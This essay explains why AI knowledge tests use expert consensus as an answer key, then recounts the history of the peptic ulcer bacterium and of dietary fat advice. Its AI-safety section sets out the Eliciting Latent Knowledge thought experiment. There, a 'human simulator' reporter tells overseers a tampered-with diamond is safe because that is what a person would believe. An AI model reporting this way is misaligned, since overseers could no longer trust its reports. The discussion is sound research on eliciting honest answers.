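# Expert Consensus as a Fallible Answer Key for Testing What AI Systems Know

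## Why is expert consensus used as the answer key for AI knowledge tests?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Along the way it takes in a great deal of correct information about the world, together with the mistakes, rumours and superstitions that people have also written down. So the reply that the program prints may be worse than the best reply it has the information to give. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, have responded with elicitation methods: procedures meant to make an AI system report what it knows, not what its trainers would say or like to hear. ("Knows" is a loose word to use of a program. Roughly, a system knows a fact in this sense if it relies on the fact to make correct predictions about other things.)

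To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need an answer key, also called ground truth, which is the set of answers that the test treats as correct. For questions about health or economics, the key is often based on expert consensus, meaning the answer that the large majority of qualified specialists would give at a stated date. But experts have sometimes agreed on things that were false, and researchers want elicitation methods largely for systems that know more than the experts do. Expert consensus is therefore an odd choice of answer key, and its use needs some explanation.

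### Practising where somebody knows the answer

Human judgement already limits ordinary training. Burns, Ye and colleagues point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and a model trained on people's ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. They doubt that larger models will fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective, not the model's capabilities.

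Some tasks can be scored without human judgment. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, makes moves that top players probably couldn't recognise as good, but the rules of the game determine who won. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra contrasted Go with what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, which have no such automatic signal. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it wrote like a random internet user.

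Cotra proposed practising on cases where someone can still find the right answer. If a model knows more medicine than most people but less than doctors, researchers can "sandwich" it between the two groups and look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. In the discussion under her post, she agreed that she should have stressed more that the experts, and any data from them, must stay out of the training process entirely.

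Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked this up into an experimental procedure.

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model already outdoes ordinary people but falls short of specialists.
2. Lay participants try to get reliable answers out of the model. They may use any technique they like, but no help from specialists, and that includes anything the specialists have written.
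3. The participants stop when they are convinced that the answers are good.
4. Only now do the specialists come in. They compare the result with what the same model produces under their own careful supervision.
5. If the participants fell short, the researchers revise the technique and start again.

The aim is a technique reliable enough to make step 4 unnecessary, because step 4 is impossible for a system that outperforms every specialist. In the team's example, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical journal.

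Their own experiment was simpler and used an existing answer key in place of the specialists. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to answer multiple-choice questions, some from practice papers for school, university and professional exams, and some about a story too long to read in the time allowed. With the assistant's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. For each task, the researchers set aside one of the five participants for doing too well unaided to stand in for a layperson (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others).

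*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, measuring a technique by the gap between what non-experts achieve with it and what experts achieve.

### The substitute, and one question worked through

A test of what a system knows can simplify this design further by using only opinions. Lay opinion stands in for human belief in general, and expert consensus stands in for the truth. Researchers gather questions on which the two differ, apply the elicitation method without showing it the expert answers, and count how often its output matches them. The method passes if it recovers the expert answer instead of the lay one.

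Expert consensus works particularly well as an answer key for testing label-free methods, which elicit a model's knowledge without using human-supplied correct answers. Burns and colleagues proposed one that searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that behaves as truth should, with a statement and its negation getting opposite values. Because such a method doesn't use the answer key, a match can't come from copying it directly.

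Suppose a survey asks "Is stress the main cause of stomach ulcers?" and most laypeople say yes. Specialists today say no, because most ulcers come from infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* or from regular use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. The researchers' method, applied to a language model, returns a probability that the answer is "yes".

- A high probability matches lay opinion. The researchers would conclude that the method had picked up what people commonly say, though the model may also just lack the medical information.
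- A low probability matches the specialists. The researchers would count this as a success, in which the method got past popular belief to something better.
- A probability near one half suggests that the model has no settled answer, or that the method failed to find it.

One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, since a coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. A test therefore needs many questions, including some on which laypeople and specialists agree. If laypeople were wrong on every question, a method that simply reversed lay opinion would get a perfect score.

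Among widely used tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to this design. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as one of the most highly cited benchmarks for factual accuracy. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people would get wrong because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack or cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They meant the key to hold the literal truth about the real world, but in practice their standard resembled that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, with a supporting source for each question. The key therefore relies on what informed people accept. Unlike in the substitute design, nobody surveyed how many laypeople hold each misconception, and the "human" score of 94% came from one person with internet access.

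### The human simulator

The test includes lay opinion because of a worry raised by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any series of actions. Some of those actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. To predict that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

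To get at that information, the developers add a component called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's calculations. They train it on situations simple enough for people to label correctly, and hope that it will also answer correctly in situations that people can't follow. Two quite different reporters would give the same answers in those simple situations, and so do equally well in training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions, and gives that as its answer. When a thief fools the camera in a way no person could spot, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

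Errors in the labels make things worse. If a human labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator is marked correct for reproducing it, while the direct translator is marked wrong for giving the right answer.

One response is to find better-informed labellers, and Christiano and colleagues consider increasingly well-informed ones. If the person who planned the tampering supplies the labels, they know things an onlooker would miss, but a reporter that simulates the best reasoning a human could do from the video still passes the training. If AI assistants teach the labellers as much new science as they can absorb, a reporter that simulates this improved human understanding also passes. That reporter gives wrong answers only when the tampering depends on something no human has understood (their example is an obscure fact about transistors), but this is the case the developers cared about.

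This is a worst-case argument, in which describing one plausible failure is enough to reject a training strategy. It is not a claim that present systems contain human simulators. Still, some experimental evidence supports taking the general danger seriously. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may stand out more strongly inside a model than truth does, and reports that no technique tested coped reliably with such distractions. The experiments did not test human beliefs themselves, but used other distractions, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one of the proposed solutions.

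On the ulcer question, the test catches a system that simulates laypeople, because it answers that stress is the main cause. An imitator, meaning a system that gives whatever answer the experts would give, true or false, answers that stress isn't the main cause and passes. A language model has plenty of material from which to become an imitator, because, as Bowman and colleagues remark, such models have memorised far more medical research than any one clinician. The rule separating experts from the participants doesn't remove the experts' textbooks from the model's training text.

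### Why researchers use consensus keys all the same

The most obvious reason is that a ready-made key lets researchers run a test, and repeat it on every new model, without a specialist on hand. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) could compare 15 language models with leading economists because a standing panel had been answering questions since 2011, producing 45,983 individual responses to 885 propositions. Those responses also show where the experts disagree, and the models did systematically worse on those propositions, which a key that records only the majority answer would have hidden.

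Consensus keys are also public, so outsiders can challenge them. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer on 100 of their questions, and the researcher disagreed with the key on 7%. A second researcher answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that some of the disagreement arose because the checkers rushed. It hardly mattered for their purposes, because the best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, and a few doubtful entries in the key can't explain a shortfall that large. This argument works well when scores are far apart or far from the top, but it weakens as models approach full marks.

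Experts are also right on most questions of this sort, including many that laypeople often get wrong. A method misled by the popular belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will probably also be misled by a specialist's mistaken belief about something harder. The test is therefore useful for weeding out bad methods.

Cotra made a more ambitious argument, that success should carry over to models that outperform the best humans. If the same tools helped less capable people match more capable ones in several fields and at several levels of skill, she saw no particular reason for the tools to stop working just as a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is reasonable if the tools worked by drawing out what the model had worked out for itself. But they might have drawn out what a better-informed group of people had written, in which case they would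 stop working once there was no such group, and the scores up to that point would look the same under either explanation.

Some questions have a source of truth other than expert consensus. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model judge which of two blog posts a man had written, and took the answer key from what the bloggers had reported about themselves. Human annotators got 60% right and the label-free method got 80%. The key could measure this difference because it didn't depend on the annotators' judgement. On their other tasks, one of which uses TruthfulQA, accuracy means agreement with the benchmark's labels. Self-reports can't establish the cause of a disease, so someone has to weigh the studies, and experts are the people qualified to do that.

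### Where the key stops

The substitute design is meant to stand in for a system that knows more than the experts, but its answer key covers only what the experts know. Canavan and colleagues score their methods against true labels but note that real tasks beyond human ability would lack them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* starts from the premise that humans would "necessarily be poor proxies for ground truth" once a model surpasses them. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, by Wen and colleagues, one contributor wrote that his hopes for the method depended on harder cases, where a system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something different.

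If a system in 1975 had inferred from scattered reports that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, its answer would have been marked wrong, because no key compiled that year would have listed a bacterium as the cause. A system that repeated the textbooks would have been marked right.

Asking experts only to rule out wrong answers doesn't help much either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes that specialists who can't name the right answer can often still rule out wrong ones, and that these exclusions are enough to evaluate a system. This is a real improvement when specialists simply don't know the answer. But if they are sure that no bacterium can live in stomach acid, they will rule out a bacterium that does, even when it is the correct answer.

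## How did medicine get the cause of peptic ulcers wrong, and how was it corrected?

Doctors had reason to believe that no bacterium could live in stomach acid, since stomach juice kills even salmonella within minutes. Treatments that reduced the acid also healed peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach (gastric ulcers) or the duodenum, the part of the intestine just below it (duodenal ulcers). Up to one person in ten gets a peptic ulcer, so specialists had many chances to notice a flaw in the accepted explanation.

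The popular story is probably wrong that one bad study in 1954 turned the profession away from a promising bacterial theory, and it exaggerates how much the profession then ignored the two Australians who revived it.

### The first bacterial theories and the case for acid

Researchers saw bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but couldn't tell which, if any, caused the ulcers. Early in the twentieth century one researcher blamed *Bacillus coli*, a common gut bacterium, but others failed to reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann explain in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) that Rosenow thought bacteria settled in the teeth, tonsils or sinuses, and that they or their toxins travelled through the blood to the stomach. His remedy was to cut out the original site of infection.

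Rosenow's work was well known, but researchers who used his technique couldn't repeat his results. Surgeons couldn't remove every possible site of infection, and many people with infected teeth were otherwise healthy. By 1940 the theory had lost credibility. The bacterial hypothesis had failed its tests, but researchers had tested the wrong bacteria, and Rosenow had looked for them outside the stomach.

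The case for acid was much better. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a medical saying since 1910. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity could produce ulcers on its own, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. It worked, and it was the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s, when the acid-suppressing drugs cimetidine and ranitidine arrived. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, healing rates were above 90% with acid treatment, compared with about 30% on a placebo.

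Once patients stopped taking the drugs, though, their ulcers usually came back. Doctors knew this and attributed it to an underlying tendency to develop ulcers that treatment didn't change.

### Palmer's 1,180 subjects

Meanwhile, people kept seeing spiral bacteria in stomachs. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron reported them in up to 37% of the stomachs they examined after surgery. In the discussion of their findings, some doctors recalled ulcers that had cleared up while they were treating patients for syphilis with heavy metals such as bismuth. Syphilis is also caused by spiral bacteria. But Freedberg and Barron's study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up.

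In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a much larger study. He examined 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with stomach complaints. He found no bacteria in the stomach lining of any of them. Infection was so common at the time that several hundred of these people must have carried the organism.

The usual explanation for why Palmer missed the bacteria is his stain. He used haematoxylin and eosin, the standard tissue dyes, which make small bacteria hard to see. A silver stain shows them far more clearly, as Freedberg and Barron had stressed in the paper Palmer cited. But the stain can't be the whole explanation, because a pathologist who looks closely enough at high magnification can see the bacteria without silver, which is how their eventual discoverer first saw them. How Palmer missed them in every case is still unclear.

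Many histories say that this study led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory. Radomski and colleagues tested that claim by checking how much support the theory still had when Palmer published. They searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, and found 184 English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 classified under the causes of peptic ulcer. They obtained 163, excluded one that was misclassified, and searched the remaining 162 for the letter strings "bacter" and "spiroch" (for spirochaetes, a type of spiral bacterium), reading every match in context.

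Four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, but only one discussed the idea in any detail. The other three listed bacteria among many possible causes. By contrast, 145 papers contained the string "acid".

That contrast is a little unfair, since a paper can mention acid without blaming it for ulcers, but four out of 162 is striking by itself. A wider PubMed search for papers containing both "peptic ulcer" and a word beginning with "bacter" found ten from 1943–1953 and 13 from 1954–1964. Most of the first ten were about subjects other than the bacterial theory, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. Almost no research on the theory was left by the time of Palmer's paper, so there was no collapse after it.

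The search covers only papers in English, the index for those years is patchy, and searching for two strings can miss an author who wrote only of streptococci or "infection". It also can't show when the theory declined, because the corpus begins in 1943. Palmer may still have done harm by discouraging anyone from trying again, but the evidence is against the idea that he stopped an active line of research. Philosophers have often used the case, most famously in Kevin Zollman's model, to show how one misleading result can spread too easily through a scientific community, so they may need a different example.

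By about 1950 many researchers thought that ulcers had several causes, rather than acid alone, but they still left out the right one, bacteria. In 1950, Sullivan and McKell expressed this view as a ratio of contributing factors, such as personality, emotional crises and heredity, to the body's resistance to ulcers. They thought a patient developed an ulcer when the ratio got too high. They considered acid essential and didn't mention bacteria. Other doctors looked for an "ulcer type" of person, encouraged by a steep rise in ulcers among soldiers during the Second World War.

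### Perth, 1979 to 1984

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a tissue sample from a patient with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Such samples had become routine because doctors could now pass a flexible viewing tube, the endoscope, down a patient's throat and snip off a piece of the lining. In 1975 two British researchers had seen bacteria in 80% of patients with gastric ulcers, but when they tried to grow the bacteria, they got *Pseudomonas*, possibly a contaminant.

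Barry Marshall, a trainee in internal medicine, joined Warren in 1981. The following year they studied 100 patients who were already having an endoscopy. Separate departments coded the questionnaires, endoscopy reports and laboratory results, and nobody saw a patient's full results until the statistician had everything. The laboratory discarded its cultures after two days, as was normal, and grew nothing from the first 34 patients. Then one plate stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday and grew colonies of a new bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*.

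Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, reported bacteria in 58 of 100 patients. Of 57 tissue samples with bacteria, 55 showed gastritis. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, and so did most of those with gastric ulcers. The link with gastritis held when they left out everyone with an ulcer, so the bacteria hadn't simply moved into existing sores.

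They could also explain how the bacteria survived. The organisms lived underneath the layer of mucus that coats the stomach, where conditions are close to neutral. Earlier researchers had sometimes cultured only the juice. Doctors had been right about the juice and wrong to extend the conclusion to the lining. (Later work showed that the bacterium also makes an enzyme that produces ammonia, which neutralises acid.)

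Relapses gave the best hint that bacteria were involved in ulcers. Cimetidine healed ulcers but left the gastritis and the bacteria. The one ulcer drug that seemed to reduce relapses, a bismuth compound, also killed the bacteria. Marshall and Warren suggested that the mysterious underlying tendency to ulcers might be a myth. But they wrote that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind", and claimed only that the bacterium was "probably" involved in ulcers.

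Other early results were mixed. *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach* (Rollason, Stone and Rhodes, 1984) reviewed 310 earlier samples and found spiral bacteria in 42% of them, which confirmed that the organism was real and common. *Relation of Campylobacter pyloridis to gastritis and peptic ulcer* (Buck, Gourley and colleagues) found it in only 10 of 17 patients with gastric ulcers, an association too weak to rule out chance.

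The bacterium was so common that there was reason to doubt it caused ulcers. J. Thomas Lamont, a gastroenterologist who was sceptical at first, told the Lasker Foundation, which gives prizes for medical research, that he would have dropped the idea after finding the bacterium in most people without ulcers too. His objection was sensible, because finding an organism in ulcer patients proves little if nearly everybody carries it.

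Marshall needed to show that the bacterium could make a healthy stomach ill. The traditional standard, Koch's postulates, requires researchers to find the organism in diseased tissue, isolate it and grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease in a new host with that culture. Attempts to infect pigs failed. In July 1984, after checking that he was free of the bacterium, Marshall drank a culture himself. Within days he was vomiting and had bad breath, and a sample taken on the tenth day showed bacteria and gastritis.

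Marshall didn't get an ulcer, so his experiment, now the most famous part of the story, showed only that the bacterium causes gastritis. Most specialists had already changed their minds by 1995, but researchers still hadn't met Koch's third condition for ulcers. They later met it in gerbils.

### The trials that settled it

Specialists changed their minds because of a kind of evidence that Koch, who worked before antibiotics, couldn't have collected. If the bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop the ulcers from coming back.

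Marshall and his colleagues tested this in Perth between 1985 and 1987, as the philosopher Paul Thagard recounts in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997). They took 100 patients who had both duodenal ulcers and the bacterium, and randomly gave each one cimetidine or bismuth, plus an antibiotic or a placebo. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients free of the bacterium and 61% of those who still had it. Within a year, ulcers returned in 21% of the patients without the infection and 84% of those with it. After seven years, 3% of the uninfected patients and 20% of the infected ones had an active ulcer.

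These figures group patients by whether the bacteria had gone, not by the treatment the researchers had assigned, and patients who clear an infection may differ in other ways from those who don't. Critics also noted that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the lining, whatever it did to bacteria, and that patients could guess what they were taking because bismuth turns stools black.

Later trials dealt with much of this. In Houston, David Graham and colleagues gave some patients ranitidine alone, and others ranitidine with bismuth and two antibiotics. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone were still infected afterwards, and 95% of them relapsed. An Austrian team left out the bismuth and combined ranitidine with two antibiotics, and the gap in recurrence was larger still, at 2% against 85%. Dutch researchers then tested how much the old treatment, acid suppression, contributed.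 Bismuth and antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid-suppressing drug raised this to 98%.

In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health put the question to a panel of 14 experts, none of whom had publicly taken a side. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes how the panel heard 22 speakers, including sceptics, over two days. The panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. It was more careful about causation, concluding that infection appeared to play an important contributory role.

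Some disagreement remained in 1995, when John Graham argued in *The Lancet* that the bacterium might just be an opportunist that accompanies ulcers, and that official bodies shouldn't recommend treatment while Koch's postulates were unmet. Ten years later Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize, and the Nobel Assembly (2005) described ulcers simply as "the result of an infection".

### Did the experts ignore the truth for decades?

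*The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an account in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, portrays gastroenterologists and surgeons as "fixed in this belief" about acid and busy comparing ways of reducing it. Marshall certainly met hostility. The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its 1983 meeting but rejected his. Referees for *The Lancet* gave the 1984 paper negative reports before the journal published it. He also couldn't get money for a trial without good evidence, which he needed a trial to produce.

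But the 1994 recommendation came less than ten years after that paper and about six years after the first large trial. That is fairly quick for a change in what doctors believed about such a common disease. By 1989 researchers had published well over 100 papers on the bacterium. Thagard also calls the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager", and says that even gastroenterologists who liked the idea were annoyed that Marshall pushed it so hard without experiments to support it, so it was reasonable to wait for trials. Ordinary practice changed more slowly than expert opinion, and in 1996 many physicians still treated ulcers only with acid-reducing drugs.

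Microbiologists accepted Marshall's hypothesis sooner than gastroenterologists did. His first international success was at a 1983 workshop in Brussels on *Campylobacter*, the group of bacteria to which his organism seemed to belong. On Thagard's account, people judge a new hypothesis by how well it fits with everything else they accept. For gastroenterologists, Marshall's hypothesis clashed with the belief that the stomach is sterile, with an established explanation of ulcers, and with the success of drugs they prescribed every day. Microbiologists had much less to give up by accepting it. Marshall himself had only just entered gastroenterology. Thagard borrows a term from American football and calls this an "epistemic end run" because the hypothesis gained support by bypassing the gastroenterologists.

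Microbiologists were not easily convinced. Martin Blaser, a specialist in infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought, "This guy is a madman." But people with his training knew how to look for the organism in their own patients, and they found it. Blaser became one of the leading researchers on it. Anyone compiling an answer key faces the difficult choice of which specialists to ask. In 1985 a panel of gastroenterologists and a panel of *Campylobacter* researchers might well have given different answers about ulcers, and gastroenterologists would have seemed the obvious choice.

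John Lykoudis fits the legend of the ignored genius much better than Marshall does. He was a general practitioner in a small Greek town who concluded in 1958 that ulcers were infectious, and treated them with a pill containing three antibiotics and vitamin A. He claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he proposed a trial to the Greek health minister, with 50 patients on his pill and 50 on standard treatment, but the authorities refused. In 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, just before other people proved his main idea right.

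In hindsight, his treatment probably did work. But his surviving notes don't record how each patient fared, and he never saw, grew or identified the bacterium he was supposedly killing. As Science-Based Medicine points out, a quack could have offered the same testimonials and the same complaints of persecution. His colleagues had little reason to believe him, but they had a much weaker excuse for refusing the trial, which would have cost little and might have brought the discovery forward by some 20 years.

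### The ulcer case as a test question

The history of what specialists accepted about ulcers is detailed enough to roughly reconstruct the answer keys to a hypothetical true-or-false test written at four different dates, with each key based on the accepted view at the time.

| Statement | 1975 | 1985 | 1995 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection is a cause of peptic ulcers. | False | Not established | True | True |
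| Bacterial infection is the main cause of peptic ulcers. | False | Not established; most specialists would say false | True, with some dissent | True, though painkillers cause many |
| Excess acid is the main cause of peptic ulcers. | True | True | False | False |
| Every peptic ulcer results from an infection. | False | False | False | False |

Answering "true" to the first statement would have been marked wrong in 1975 and right by 1995, although nothing about ulcers had changed. That is why it is tempting to use past reversals to test whether a system can be right when the experts are wrong.

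The 1985 column is the hardest to fill in because Marshall and Warren themselves had just written that the cause of peptic ulcers was unknown. A careful author would probably have left out the first two statements or allowed "not established" as an answer. If the format demanded true or false, the key would have followed the majority view and been wrong on both. A system that answered "true" would have been correct, but it would have gone beyond what the published evidence could support. Whether that should count as knowledge or a lucky guess depends on how the system reached its answer, which the mark doesn't record.

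The wording matters most in the 1995 column. By then it was safe to say that bacteria were "a cause" of ulcers, since this fits the panel's phrase about a contributory role. David Graham accepted the stronger claim that they were "the main cause", but John Graham did not. The claim that they caused "every ulcer" was false, because painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen accounted for about a third of gastric ulcers, according to the 1990s figures Thagard gives. The Nobel Assembly's 2005 wording, read literally, is closest to this false claim. A question such as "Do bacteria cause stomach ulcers?" could mean any of the three, so a system could be marked wrong for being too precise.

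Dorer, Talarico and Salama (2009) estimated in *Helicobacter pylori's Unconventional Role in Health and Disease* that half the world's population carries the bacterium and that 10–20% of those infected develop ulcers. Most infected people therefore never get an ulcer, even though infection causes most ulcers. Who falls ill depends partly on their genes, their environment and the strain they carry. Acid matters too, because duodenal ulcers are associated with high acid secretion. The specialists of 1975 were right that acid contributes to ulcers, and an answer key based on their views would have been wrong only where it named acid as the main cause and ruled out bacteria.

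An answer key can also give credit for a wrong belief, as with the earlier question of whether stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers. In the 1950s many doctors would have said yes, at least for patients with the "ulcer type" of personality. By about 1980 specialists considered acid the main cause, so the careful answer was already no, several years before anyone had good evidence about bacteria. A system that had learned the acid theory would have answered this question correctly in 1980 and would still do so today.

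Even today's answer key may become outdated. Infection has become much rarer in rich countries, while painkillers remain in wide use. If this continues, "bacterial infection is the main cause of peptic ulcers" could become false in one country while staying true in another, without anyone having made a mistake. To mark that question fairly, the key would need to specify both the country and the date.

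## Was the advice on dietary fat overturned?

The advice on dietary fat, which people often cite as another case where the experts turned out to be wrong, was only partly overturned. "Fat is bad for you" combines several recommendations: to eat less fat of every kind, to eat less saturated fat, to replace it with something else, to avoid cholesterol in food and, much later, to avoid trans fat. US authorities have dropped their limits on total fat and on cholesterol in food. They have kept their limit on saturated fat, which specialists still argue about. They now condemn trans fat, which earlier advice had helped to spread.

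Saturated fat is mostly solid at room temperature and comes from butter, cheese, red meat and a few plants such as coconut and palm. Unsaturated fat is mostly liquid and comes from fish, nuts and most vegetable oils. It is monounsaturated if its carbon chain has one double bond, like most of the fat in olive oil, and polyunsaturated if it has more, like most of the fat in soybean or corn oil.

The case against saturated fat is that eating it in place of unsaturated fat raises LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, and that higher LDL cholesterol leads to more heart attacks. Nearly all specialists accept the effect on LDL cholesterol, but they disagree about whether changing people's diets has been shown to prevent heart attacks and deaths.

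### Low-fat diets

The American physiologist Ancel Keys began to suspect diet when heart attacks became more common after the Second World War. In the 1950s, his team began following more than 11,000 healthy middle-aged men in seven countries, as Nautilus' *The Strange Paradox in the RFK Jr. Diet Guidelines* (2026) recounts. Populations that ate more saturated fat had more coronary heart disease, in which the arteries supplying the heart narrow. But men on Crete got about 40% of their calories from fat, mostly olive oil, and had very little heart disease. The study therefore gave Keys reason to suspect saturated fat, but not to advise people to avoid fat in general. It was also weak evidence about causes, because the populations differed in many ways besides diet.

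The advice went further than this evidence. According to Undark's *Why It Still Makes Sense to Limit Saturated Fats* (2026), by the 1960s a low-fat diet was recommended for healthy people as well as heart patients. The first federal dietary guidelines, in 1980, warned against too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, and suggested eating more carbohydrates instead. In 1990 the government set numerical limits of no more than 30% of calories from fat and less than 10% from saturated fat.

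Obesity and diabetes then rose steeply, and critics blame the advice. But Americans were also eating more calories overall. Few of them follow the guidelines, according to the Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee (2024), the outside scientists who review the evidence before each new edition.

The largest test of low-fat eating was the Women's Health Initiative trial, whose results were published in 2006. Researchers randomly assigned 48,835 American women aged 50 to 79 either to eat as usual or to attend sessions that taught them to cut fat to 20% of their calories and eat more vegetables, fruit and grains. By the sixth year, the share of calories from fat was about 8 percentage points lower in the low-fat group. Over an average of eight years, 0.63% of the low-fat group developed coronary heart disease each year, compared with 0.65% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to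 chance.

The trial didn't test replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat, because the women cut down on both and their LDL cholesterol barely fell. But if eating less fat of every kind did much to protect the heart, a trial this large should have shown it. The guidelines no longer limit total fat. *Giant Study Reveals The Secret to Heart Health* (Cassella, 2026) describes another large study suggesting that neither a low-fat nor a low-carbohydrate diet is the key to a healthy heart.

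### Cholesterol in food, and trans fat

The American Heart Association was advising people to eat less cholesterol by the 1960s, and the usual limit became 300 milligrams a day, which is less than two eggs contain. The federal guidelines dropped the numerical limit in 2015. The liver makes most of the body's cholesterol, and in most people the cholesterol in food changes the level in the blood only slightly. Specialists still regard high LDL cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease. The test question "Is cholesterol bad for you?" would therefore have two defensible answers, one for cholesterol in food and one for cholesterol in the blood.

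Trans fat comes closest to the popular story of experts getting it wrong. It forms when manufacturers partially hydrogenate vegetable oil to turn it into a spreadable solid. *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* (2026), which the US health and agriculture departments published to support their latest guidelines, describes its history. Shortenings and margarines made this way went on sale in 1911. From 1961 the Heart Association advised people to replace animal fats with polyunsaturated oils, and many households replaced butter with margarine. By 1990 trans fat supplied about 2.6% of Americans' calories. In 1993, federal rules let manufacturers label these margarines "cholesterol free", while butter didn't qualify for a health claim.

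Feeding experiments had meanwhile found that trans fat raises LDL cholesterol and lowers HDL cholesterol, the kind associated with less heart disease. Trans fat was probably worse than the saturated fat it had replaced. In 2002 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that people should eat as little industrial trans fat as possible. Its use fell sharply, and regulators later banned partially hydrogenated oils.

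A careful answer key from 1985 might have contained nothing false about trans fat itself, because the Heart Association had recommended polyunsaturated oils. But it would probably have listed margarine as better for the heart than butter, which was false of many margarines sold then. That answer is true of most margarines today because manufacturers have changed the recipe.

### Saturated fat in cohort studies

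Much of the evidence on saturated fat comes from cohort studies, in which researchers record what people eat and then track who falls ill. In 2010 Siri-Tarino and colleagues pooled 21 of these studies, covering nearly 350,000 people. Those who ate the most saturated fat had about the same rate of cardiovascular disease (heart disease and stroke) as those who ate the least. Chowdhury and colleagues found much the same in 2014 with a larger set of studies. Some journalists concluded that butter was harmless.

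The main criticism of both reviews is that they didn't specify what people ate instead. People who eat less saturated fat usually eat more of something else, which in many of these cohorts was probably white bread and sugar. Finding little difference might mean only that saturated fat is about as bad for the heart as refined carbohydrate. Christopher Gardner, who led the advisory committee's review of saturated fat, told the consumer group CSPI that "the comparisons were wide open". Researchers could compare beef with chicken, for example, or with beans.

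Critics of the 2010 review also objected that many of its studies had adjusted for blood cholesterol. If saturated fat causes harm by raising cholesterol, this adjustment removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. Diet questionnaires are also inaccurate, and random errors in them make a real association look smaller.

*Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* covers 32 reviews published between 2001 and 2025. Most found no significant relationship between saturated fat and cardiovascular disease. But six reviews that used statistical models to estimate the effect of replacing saturated fat suggested it was more harmful than polyunsaturated fat. The 32 reviews are also not fully independent, because reviews in this field draw on many of the same cohorts.

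People who switched from butter to vegetable oil were often following official advice, and such people tend to look after their health in other ways too. *The Scientific Foundation* raises this objection to the models and adds that they estimate the effect of dietary changes that participants never made. The cohort studies may therefore understate the harm of saturated fat when researchers ignore what replaces it, and overstate the benefit of replacing it when they account for the replacement.

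### The trials, and which of them to count

Randomised trials avoid the problem of health-conscious people choosing the recommended diet. In 2020 Hooper and colleagues updated their review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The update included 15 trials with 56,675 adults, followed for an average of 4.7 years, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Reducing Saturated Fat Intake to Decrease the Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*. People assigned to eat less saturated fat had 17% fewer cardiovascular events. The effect on deaths was unclear. The best estimate was a 4% reduction, but the data were compatible with anything from 10% fewer deaths to 3% more. Most participants came from the Women's Health Initiative, but the main findings held when the reviewers left that trial out.

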